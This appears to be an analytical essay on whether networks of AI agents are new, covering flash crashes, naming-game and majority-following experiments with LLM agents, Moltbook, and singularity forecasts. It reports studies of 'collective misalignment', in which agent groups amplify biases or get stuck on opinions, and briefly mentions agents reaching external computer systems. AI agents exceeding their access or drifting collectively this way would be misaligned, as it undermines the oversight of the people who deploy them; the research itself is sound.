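Genewein and colleagues compare three ways in which AI could improve itself with three processes that made people more capable. Better code and chips correspond to genetic evolution, tools, proofs and papers that later systems can use to cultural evolution, and a division of labour to specialisation in human societies. As an example of specialisation, they note that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had spent his days farming. For people, genetic change has been by far the slowest of the three processes. An AI system's code can be changed within minutes, so this route may matter much more for AI.

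People have long redesigned things on purpose, including other minds, as when breeders turned wolves into sheepdogs. AI systems already contribute to their own design in a similar way. Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs, keeps the versions that score best and repeats the process. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in neural networks, and has improved circuits for chips. This is variation and selection with better-informed variations, so it differs from breeding and engineering in degree. A system that redesigned its own way of learning without human help would differ in kind, because no person or animal can rewrite the rules by which its synapses change.

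Signal speed is the weakest candidate for a feature without evolutionary precedent. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and light in a glass fibre travels about 1.7 million times as fast. But the Internet is so much larger than a brain that a signal still takes far longer to cross it. Within a data centre 300 metres wide, though, light crosses in 1.5 microseconds, while a nerve signal at top speed needs a little over a millisecond to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Animals also signal with light and electricity. Fireflies court one another with flashes, and some fish in African and South American rivers communicate through weak electric fields. Computer networks differ in degree, by sending more information over longer distances.

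The remaining candidate is that software has no body to maintain. Solé and colleagues write that artificial systems can be "copied, paused, reset, or restarted without intrinsic loss". They relate this to agency, which they define as how much a system's own choices affect its chances of continuing to exist. Suppose an animal has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the winter if it stores food and 10 per cent if it does not. Its choice changes its chance of survival by 80 percentage points. If a company will keep a chatbot running whatever the chatbot does, the chatbot has no agency by this measure.

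Viruses show that separation from a body is old. Outside a cell, a virus particle is inactive and uses no energy, and it relies on its host's machinery to reproduce. In 2014, researchers reported that a virus frozen in Siberian soil for about 30,000 years could still infect amoebae. Software also needs hosts, in the form of computers, power stations and the people who run them. But a virus reproduces only if its genes lead cells to copy it, so its survival still depends on its traits. A chatbot's survival may not depend on its traits, but that is because of its owner's policy. If the owner kept only the most successful programs, their survival would depend on their traits too.

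### Price spikes too fast for people

Stock markets are a test of whether speed alone makes a network unprecedented. Their trading programs deal with one another in thousandths of a second, and nobody controls the whole. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for events too fast for anyone to stop. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose by the same criteria.

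They found 18,520 such events, at least a dozen per trading day. The crash and the spike they show in detail each lasted 25 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate.

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of price crashes and spikes lasting longer than about a second followed a power law, as price changes over longer periods do. The fit broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. They interpreted this as the point where people stop taking part and machines alone set the price.

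Their explanation is a model in which traders compete for limited gains. Each trader looks at whether the last *m* price movements were up or down and has a few strategies, which are rules for whether to buy or sell after each pattern. It uses whichever strategy has done best recently and doesn't trade if none has done well. The model contains 2^(*m* + 1) different strategies. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so their *m* is small. This leaves them few strategies, and many use the same one.

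Suppose there are 1,000 traders. If *m* is 3, they share 16 strategies, so about 62 traders use each one and sell at the same time. If *m* is 13, there are 16,384 strategies, so traders rarely share one and their orders mostly cancel out. For traders with two strategies each, Johnson and colleagues' formulas give a typical price swing of between 144 and 204 when *m* is 3 and about 31 when *m* is 13, in units of one trader's effect on the price. Doubling the number of traders doubles the swing when *m* is 3 but raises it by little more than a third when *m* is 13.

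In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami news release, Johnson described such a group as a "cyber mob" that attacks one part of the market. Similarly, animals that all feed in the same way exhaust the same patch together. Slow traders also crowd into the same strategy. On 19 October 1987 the main American share index fell by more than 22 per cent, partly because many large funds followed the same plan to sell as prices fell.

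Crowding may not be the right explanation for most of the fast events. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, found 5,529 such events among large American companies in 2007 and 2008. In about 60 per cent, one large order moved the price by at least half a per cent, and a person could have placed that order. They concluded that their analysis did not support Johnson's account, although their data recorded times only to the nearest second. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes these crashes to regulation and the splitting of trade among many exchanges, which encouraged traders to use orders that sweep through several exchanges at once.

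Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the analysis with much finer timing, on 100 heavily traded stocks a year. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, of which 444 came from American Airlines shares on a single day. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened before an event began, and the largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. Both findings suggest the price moved because few offers were left. If the best offer to buy is at $100 and traders cancel all the others above $99, even a modest sale can push the price down by 1 per cent. They argue that this mechanism works the same way whether the traders are people or programs. However, they did not have the full list of standing orders and do not rule out other causes.

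Crowding and a shortage of offers are both old mechanisms, so the events are new only in speed. The speed still matters a great deal, because people can no longer step in once an event has begun. Any protection has to be in place beforehand, such as an automatic halt or the extra traders with contrary strategies that Johnson and colleagues suggest. Events faster than human reaction time can therefore change who controls a system without making its behaviour harder to explain. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a review of networks in which people and programs interact, reaches a compatible view. It argues that nobody can deduce the outcomes from the people or the machines alone, but that patterns of competition, coordination and contagion recur across very different cases.

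### Limits that apply to every network

The main objection to the case for novelty is that the same laws of physics, information and strategy govern every network, evolved or built. Genewein and colleagues accept much of this. They list limits that would still apply to a system that outperformed large groups of human experts at almost everything. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum of energy. Building things and watching living organisms grow take time, measurements are never perfect, and some problems have no general solution method.

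Physical limits often leave so much room that they predict little. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain's 20 watts could power nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. A brain is usually estimated to do roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, hundreds of thousands of times fewer. Brains and computers both obey the limit, but we can't use it to predict which of them will do something new. Genewein and colleagues likewise admit that their list rarely settles whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible.

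Information theory is more useful when a network runs close to its limits. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel can carry at most *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits a second without error, where *B* is its range of frequencies and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 cycles a second and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits a second. Engineers can raise that limit only by widening the range or strengthening the signal relative to the noise, and the same would be true for an evolving animal.

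Game theory makes the most specific predictions. Suppose two animals contest food worth 2 points, and losing a fight subtracts 6. "Hawks" always fight, while "doves" give way to hawks and share with other doves. Two hawks average (2 − 6)/2 = −2 each, a hawk takes 2 from a dove, and two doves get 1 each. If a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 4*p* and a dove 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is one third, and the population settles there because either type does better when it is rarer than that. The result requires only that more successful strategies spread, so it also holds for programs if their owners run more copies of the ones that do better.

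It also casts doubt on one prediction that does rely on a lack of precedent. Hinton suggests that digital intelligences should be less susceptible to religion and wars because they are immortal and did not evolve. But competition for something scarce can produce fighting among agents with no evolutionary past, as long as winners multiply. Exact copies with the same goal fit his view better, since none gains by defeating another. Even this case has a precedent in biology, where some aphids are sterile soldiers that die defending their clones, and their genes survive in the sisters they protect. Models from rival companies don't share a common interest in this way, so the hawks and doves remain the better guide to them.

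## What networks of AI agents have shown

Researchers can now test predictions like the hawk–dove calculation on AI agents built on language models. They can also run the same group a thousand times and count the outcomes, which they cannot do with the Internet. Unlike routers or cells, these agents can read, write and reason to some degree. Researchers decide which agents meet and what each one sees, but not what the group ends up doing.

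### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents could agree on a name with nobody in charge. Each group had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a group.

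With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter, as did groups that could choose from all 26.

In a mathematical model called the naming game, agents only remember the words they have met and, after a match, drop all but the matching word. They still settle on one shared word, so this kind of agreement requires neither reasoning nor a human mind. Matches among the AI agents became more common along much the same curve as in the model. Damon Centola and Baronchelli had seen human volunteers agree in a similar way in 2015.

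All ten letters were equally good, so under the theoretical model each should have won equally often, but some won far more often than others. An initial preference for those letters may not fully explain the difference, because agents with no memory of earlier games showed no significant preference in their first choice with two of the four AI models.

Ashery and colleagues traced the effect in a version with only two letters, Q and M. New Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, showing no measurable preference. After a match they almost always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. A preference for M appeared after two mismatches. Agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. By the third game agents were choosing M 56 per cent of the time, which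 made further matches on M more likely.

The bias that Ashery and colleagues found was present in every agent, in how the model responds to certain histories. They describe it as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias, but a test on agents with no history could not detect it. Copies of one model all have the same quirks, so the quirks add up, whereas the quirks of different people in a group may offset one another.

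Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models on every possible history, of which there are 1,365 with two words and a memory of five games. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each history, and used these probabilities to simulate very large groups with little computation. They chose eleven pairs of words, many linked to social prejudice. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs, groups of ten in 72 per cent, groups of 100 in 98 per cent and groups of 1,000 in practically all.

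Some groups reversed their members' initial preference. New Llama agents chose "straight" more often than "gay", but groups of six or more moved to "gay". In the standard naming game, each member's preference stays fixed, so a group can only amplify a preference its members already have. Flint and colleagues know of no standard model of this type that creates a preference from nothing or reverses one.

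Large groups were nevertheless easier to predict than small ones. In a small group, the winner depends on which agents happen to meet first. These accidents average out in a large group, so Flint and colleagues could predict the winner from equations for the share of agents with each history. The equations do not track individual agents, so by Bedau's test the outcome for a large group is resultant.

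Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to overturn a convention. Once a group had settled on one letter, they added agents that always chose the other. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough. Among the AI agents, the figure ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. These agents remembered only three games instead of five, which probably made them easier to sway. Even so, an estimate of a group's security based on the human figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

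Researchers have also let agents talk freely in simulated towns. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave 25 agents homes, jobs and daily routines, and gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Twelve agents heard about the party and five turned up. Emergence AI has since reported that agents in its own virtual towns developed private vocabularies. Based on the naming game, one would expect this among agents that talk mostly to one another, and human trades and families do it too. Emergence AI sells agents, so it benefits if they seem inventive. Outside researchers would need to see the agents' instructions to judge how much of the vocabulary the agents invented themselves.

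### Following the majority

An agent in the naming game sees only its own partners' choices. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) instead showed agents the current opinions of everyone else in the group. Every agent started with one of two meaningless opinions, k and z. The experimenters repeatedly picked an agent at random, gave it the list of the others' opinions and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and earned no reward, and neither opinion was correct. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

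Let *m* be the lead of opinion k as a fraction of the group. If 30 agents support k and 20 support z, *m* is (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. The probability that an agent chose k was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If *β* is 2, an agent that sees 60 per cent support for k chooses k with a probability of 69 per cent, so the lead tends to grow. If *β* is ½, the probability is 55 per cent, and the lead tends to shrink. The dividing line is *β* = 1.

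Physicists use this formula in the simplest model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of the others. In a magnet, *β* falls as the temperature rises, and the magnetism disappears once *β* drops below 1.

Complete agreement needs a larger *β*. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the opposite opinion with a probability of about e^(−2*β*), so a group of *N* agents has about *N* × e^(−2*β*) dissenters at any moment. This number is below one only if *β* is more than half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for a group of 50 and about 3.5 for a group of 1,000.

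For most models, however, *β* falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a largest group that can reach agreement in a reasonable time. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents had to split up whenever they disagreed, and they kept splitting until the groups were small enough to reach agreement.

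De Marzo and colleagues saw no substantial change in *β* when they raised the setting that controls a model's randomness from 0.2 to 1. This counts against a simple explanation for the match with magnets, which is that language models use the same formula to turn their scores for two options into probabilities. The curve would then appear if the scores differed in proportion to the lead, but *β* should have fallen to a fifth. In the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve and tended to go against small majorities, although De Marzo says in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* that every model tested obeys the law.

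The largest group of agents that could agree grew steeply with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. De Marzo and colleagues compare this with primates, which tend to live in larger groups when their species has a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar used that relation to estimate that people can maintain about 150 stable relationships. The AlphaGalileo press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* gives the human limit as 150 to 200 and concludes that the models do significantly better.

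Dunbar's number is about relationships, which require people to remember who is who and how everyone gets along. The agents had no relationships to maintain, because each one received a complete list of opinions and then forgot it. People can also coordinate in much larger groups when they can perceive the whole crowd, as when thousands in a concert hall or stadium start to clap in time. The GPT-4 Turbo result at 1,000 agents comes from a single run, so the evidence for the largest groups is thin. DeCasien's findings about diet also cast doubt on the primate side of the comparison.

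Agents can also agree on an opinion that they would not have chosen by themselves. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in groups of 50 agents, using 100 pairs of real opinions. The formula still fitted nearly every case once they replaced *m* with *m* + *h*, where *h* measures the model's own leaning.

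Agents built on the model Gemma 3 always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting point. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split settled on gender self-identification. But when 45 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it.

According to the formula, when *β* is 2, a group can get stuck on the view its members lean against if an agent facing an even split would choose its favoured view less than about 74 per cent of the time. When *β* is 3, the limit rises to about 93 per cent, so strong conformity can override even a strong leaning. The condition held for over 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma, 60 per cent with Gemini and 30 per cent with ChatGPT.

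When 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a group of 50 and later left, the group kept the opinion they had brought, much as a steel needle stays magnetised after the magnet is removed. On renewable energy, however, a group returned to its original view even after 225 such agents had joined and left. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for a group that stays trapped in the new opinion. They are comparing the group with its members' own leaning, which could itself be wrong.

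Larger groups found it harder to agree when every agent saw all the others, but they agreed more predictably in the naming game, where agents meet in pairs. A forecast about a network of agents therefore has to specify what each agent can see. In both kinds of experiment, researchers could predict much of the group's behaviour by measuring how single agents respond to others, without comparing the network to brains or evolution.

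### Debates inside one model

Evans and colleagues' evidence that reasoning models debate with themselves comes from a January 2026 study by Junsol Kim, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others. They used another language model to search for signs of conversation in the reasoning that models wrote out for more than 8,000 problems. Questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and internal disagreements were much more common in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which developers had trained to reason, than in that of comparable models without that training. Kim's team called these patterns "societies of thought".

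In a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, they also found an internal signal linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this signal, the model's accuracy on a number puzzle rose from 27 to 55 per cent. This shows that the conversational style can affect accuracy. But the gain may have come simply from rechecking the arithmetic, which a careful person working alone also does.

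In 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams in 180 arrangements, keeping the computing budget the same. On a financial task easily divided into independent parts, a team with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Human teams also have trouble with work that cannot be shared out without losing track of it. The results support Evans and colleagues' forecast of a plural intelligence explosion for divisible work, but count against it for other work.

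### Moltbook

Agents also interact outside laboratories, and in one incident in 2026 collaborating agents reached external computer systems. The largest public gathering of agents is Moltbook, a website launched in January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that the accounts are supposed to belong to AI agents. People set the agents up and write their instructions, and the agents post, comment and vote. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) recounts that some observers saw the site as a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents. Meta acquired the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

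De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October. The site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but only about 185,000 had posted or commented. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. The table compares their main measurements with earlier studies of people on Reddit and, in the last row, Twitter.

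| Comparison | Moltbook | People |
|---|---|---|
| How much rarer a thread becomes if it has ten times as many comments | about 17 times | 5 to 8 times |
| Direct replies to a post whose thread is ten times as large | about 11 times as many | about 10 times as many |
| Upvotes on a post whose thread is ten times as large | about 6 times as many | about 10 times as many |
| Growth rate of a ten-hour-old thread, compared with a one-hour-old one | about a seventeenth | about a tenth |

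The direct replies match closely. Thread sizes and the decline of attention follow the same general shape but differ in their numbers. The clearest difference is in voting. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia tested four explanations, including hidden downvotes and the author's popularity, but none accounted for it. Threads on Moltbook also grow wider without growing deeper. The longest chain of replies in a typical discussion has three comments, regardless of the total number of comments.

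The similarities are weak evidence that agents behave like people, because skewed size distributions have many possible causes and Moltbook copies Reddit's design. When a site ranks posts by votes, popular posts get more attention, whether the voters are people or agents.

Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, asked whether agents that share a thread form a real group. Of the Moltbook threads they analysed, 97 per cent had at least three participants, which makes them what network science calls higher-order interactions. They then measured how equally active the participants were, on a scale where 1 means that everyone in a thread takes part in the same number of threads across the site, and lower values mean that a few very active accounts dominate. Moltbook scored 0.41, Reddit 0.52,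 and face-to-face meetings at a scientific conference 0.69. Lu and colleagues call the pattern on Moltbook "topological collapse", because what looks like a group discussion is mostly one hub with spectators who do not respond to one another.

They argue that this prevents collective behaviour, since some habits spread only when several members of a group reinforce them. In their simulations, 100 simple agents met in groups of three and tended to adopt a habit if most of the others in the group had it. When 5 per cent of agents started with the habit, it nearly died out. When 15 per cent did, 97 per cent ended up with it. But a lack of real groups stops only habits that need group support. When the agents met in pairs and could pick up the habit from a single partner, it spread from 5 per cent to 91 per cent.

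Lu and colleagues also ran discussions among agents built on 22 language models and concluded that a society of agents is limited by how the agents are connected, not by how capable they are. The equality score was nearly the same for every model, but this was almost inevitable because the experimenters decided which agents would share a thread. The choice of model had a large effect on whether agents adopted a proposed rule for discussions, with the share that did ranging from almost none to almost all.

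Lu and colleagues' figure that 93.5 per cent of Moltbook posts receive no reply also needs caution, because it describes the site's first months. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia used the site's own comment totals up to October, and their counts imply that about 56 per cent of posts had no comments. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that, with data from only one such site, they cannot tell whether the agents or the site's design caused the collapse.

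People also strongly influenced what appeared on Moltbook. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Lu and colleagues looked for four signs of coordinated accounts, such as posting several times within seconds, and found at least one in 66 per cent of active agents and at least two in 37 per cent.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that anyone with the right access key could post in an agent's name. Agents running on their own on Moltbook's usual software wake at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. On this basis, the study classed about 15 per cent of active agents as autonomous and about 55 per cent as influenced by people. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either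 came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

There are too many comments for humans to plausibly control each one directly, so some studies have looked for social behaviour among the agents themselves. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. They posted more after receiving many upvotes, picked up the habits of each community and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts drew hostile replies, but the agents rarely escalated quarrels and usually dropped out instead. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents barely adapted to the partners they talked with. The findings are compatible if votes influence agents more than conversation does, but they suggest that the agents were responding to scores more than forming a society.

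### Inherited or rediscovered

Language models learn from text written by people, including Reddit discussions and probably papers about the naming game. Agents that behave like people may just be imitating them. If so, their behaviour does not show that groups of intelligent agents of any origin tend towards human patterns.

Some of the patterns can arise without imitation of human text, as when the agents in the mathematical naming game reach agreement. Neural networks can also invent signals before they have learned any language. In 2016 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues trained pairs of networks together. One network saw two pictures and sent a symbol to indicate one of them, and the other had to pick the right picture. The pairs learned to do this almost perfectly. But in 2017 Satwik Kottur and colleagues found that codes invented this way usually have little of the structure of human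 language unless the experimenters restrict the networks' memory and vocabulary. Agents can rediscover how to agree on signals, but the human character of their language probably comes from human text.

The source of the group biases is less clear. Flint and colleagues suggest that a model's initial preferences may reflect its training text, its later training or the wording of the instructions, but they could not separate these influences. Ashery and colleagues got similar results with models that had not had the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so the biases can arise without it. The training text cannot be the whole explanation. Models from different companies learn from broadly similar text, yet when groups had to choose between "her" and "his", two models settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

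The agents could follow the majority because their models were trained on text by people, who often go along with others and write about doing so. The instructions may also have encouraged it by describing the other agents as "all your friends". De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tried other wordings, including some that did not mention friends, and the most advanced models hardly changed their behaviour.

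Imitation probably explains much of what looks human on Moltbook, because the agents have seen similar settings many times in their training text. *MoltNet* found that the agents drifted further from their assigned characters the more they interacted, whereas people tend to specialise. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes this as a drift "toward broader training-data behavior". The ways the agents differ from people are more informative, since the agents could not have copied them from Reddit. Some of these differences, such as the rarity of downvotes (about three in every thousand votes), may be a side effect of training chatbots to be agreeable.

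The debates inside reasoning models probably come from both human writing and training that rewards correct answers. Developers now rely more on reward training, so agents should lose the similarities to people that came from imitation, but keep those that follow from the mathematics of how groups reach agreement, as in the naming game.

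## Forecasts of a singularity drawn from evolution and from brains

Researchers could check their predictions about groups of AI agents by running the groups again, but nobody can do that with a technological singularity. Some forecasters instead extend curves fitted to the growth of the human population or to the milestones of evolution. Others estimate how much computation a brain or all of evolution has performed, and when machines will match it. All of them assume that the past process resembles the future one closely enough to predict its date, and some of the dates they predicted have now arrived.

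### Infinitely many people by November 2026

In 1960 the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in *Science* for the number of people alive in year *t*:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, so *N* becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. It falls on Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the prediction and was using the equation to get attention.

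Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster's team thought people might be an exception because they can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster per person. If the growth rate per person is proportional to the population *N*, then *N* increases by *N*²/*C* a year, where *C* is a constant. The solution is *N* = *C*/(*t\** − *t*), where *t\** is the singular date, when *N* becomes infinite. Under this rule each doubling takes half the time left before *t\**, as in Yudkowsky's illustration of computers that double their speed ever faster. Under ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, and the population never becomes infinite.

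The team fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The table compares the formula's predictions with what happened afterwards.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
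| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

The formula did well for decades. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose 2026 essay Nautilus summarises, found that it beat the official projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. Umpleby's 1987 note was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, found the population still ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994. But SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the formula's failure to about 1993.

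The pattern had changed much earlier, however. Growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. It stayed faster than the formula predicted until the mid-1970s, by which time the population was more than a tenth above the predicted total. Growth then fell below the predicted rate, but the excess took about twenty years to disappear, so comparing only the totals would have hidden the change for two decades.

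The formula failed because population growth stopped speeding up as the population got larger. Larger and richer societies produced more food and better medicine, but richer people chose to have fewer children, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The formula could not have held until 2026 in any case. About a quarter of all people are women aged 15 to 49. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25 per cent a year, and from the end of 2022 the formula required faster growth than that. On the predicted day, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

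Birchenall thinks von Foerster's team mistook the conditions of one period for permanent ones. He calculates that someone who extended the Neolithic trend from 200 BCE would have expected the population to reach today's size by the year 1000.

### Milestones from early life to the Internet

A longer record might be less affected by the peculiarities of one period. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the time between major events from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet, and the gaps shrink steadily towards the present. He took one version of the list from the physicist Theodore Modis, whose *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) pooled all 302 events from timelines in sources such as Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Modis treated each cluster of dates as one milestone. At about the same time, the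 Russian physicist Panov compiled a shorter list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, measured the pace of evolution on both lists as one divided by the number of years to the next milestone. He then looked for the curve that fitted best. For Modis's list it was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)^1.003

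and for Panov's it was 1.886 / (2027 − *t*)^1.01. The exponents are so close to 1 that the formulas have almost the same shape as von Foerster's. For the year 1775, the first one gives 2.054/254, or one milestone every 124 years. Modis put the industrial revolution in 1775 and the next milestone, modern physics with the car and the aeroplane, in 1900, which is a gap of 125 years.

Korotayev reports that each formula explains 99.9 per cent of the variation in its list. That figure is easier to reach than it sounds, because the rates span eight powers of ten. Even if every gap differed from the formula by a factor of two, the formula would still explain about 98 per cent of the variation on a logarithmic scale. The gaps on Modis's list typically differ from the formula by only about 20 per cent, so the pattern does need an explanation.

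Korotayev says he had serious doubts about the choice and dating of the milestones. He changed his mind because two lists with no source in common produced nearly the same formula, and because population had followed a similar formula. He concluded that a simple law has governed the growth of complexity on Earth for four billion years.

But two independent compilers can both choose events that crowd toward the present. Suppose a list has one event a million years before some date, and others 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years before it. The gaps are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, so the rate over each gap is about 1.11 divided by the time left at its start. Any list whose events are spread evenly over the powers of ten gives an exponent of 1, whatever the events are. People tend to make such lists because they know more about the recent past. Modis raised this possibility himself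 in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), ten years after his first paper, when he asked whether the crowding of milestones is "simply a matter of perception". A friend had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or anyone a thousand years from now, would agree.

Critics often object that the events on Kurzweil's graph are hand-picked. Modis, who assembled them, describes more specific faults. Only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Specialists covered only their own periods, so some periods count for more than others. Averaging the clusters also shifted the dates of events, so the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago is listed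 at about 55 million.

The fit cannot reveal such faults, because the formula uses only the dates. In Modis's 2012 version, people invented agriculture 19,200 years ago and learned techniques for starting fires 11,000 years ago. The version that Korotayev analysed has the two inventions the other way round, yet the fit is identical.

The date of the singularity is also less certain than the two close results suggest. It depends mostly on the last few gaps, and each on its own implies a different year. With the constant kept at 2.054, the gap from the Renaissance to the industrial revolution gives 2106, the gap after 1775 2032, the gap after 1900 2003, and the gap after 1950 2042. Panov's own method, which assumes that each phase is about 2.67 times shorter than the one before, gave 2004. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, had calculated 1981 from his own list.

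### An explosion, a turning point or neither

Korotayev's two dates fall inside the window of 2005 to 2030 that Vinge had chosen for other reasons, but Korotayev does not expect an explosion. Population followed a curve of the same shape, with a singular date of 2027, but its growth began to slow a few decades earlier. He therefore reads the singular date as a sign of a turning point, after which evolution slows, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. Korotayev (2022) repeated this reading in a lecture. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also predicts that the trend will break as population growth did, and raises the question of how people could reach a rate of change they can control.

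This is also an argument from analogy, and it depends on why population growth slowed. In Korotayev's account, more people meant more inventors, whose inventions supported more people. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in a 2019 essay (also on the SSC Podcast, 2019) that this loop broke around 1960 because extra wealth no longer led to more people. AI could restore the loop. If a company can use its profits to buy chips, and use the chips to run programs that do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on how many children people have. The decline in births is a reason to expect slower progress only while people do most of the inventing.

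Modis also expects a slowdown, for a more general reason. He holds that every natural growth process follows an S-curve called a logistic, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth that remains before a ceiling. Early on, an S-curve looks like an exponential. The exponential is only 11 per cent higher when the process has reached 10 per cent of its ceiling, but twice as high when it has reached half.

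The two curves gave different forecasts for the years after 2000. Modis's exponential fit put the next milestone in 2009 and others in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after. His S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In a later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that none of the first three milestones on the exponential trend had appeared, and suggested that the S-curve's milestone around 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and related fields. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he already counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. By that count, a milestone arrived at least eight years before the S-curve predicted.

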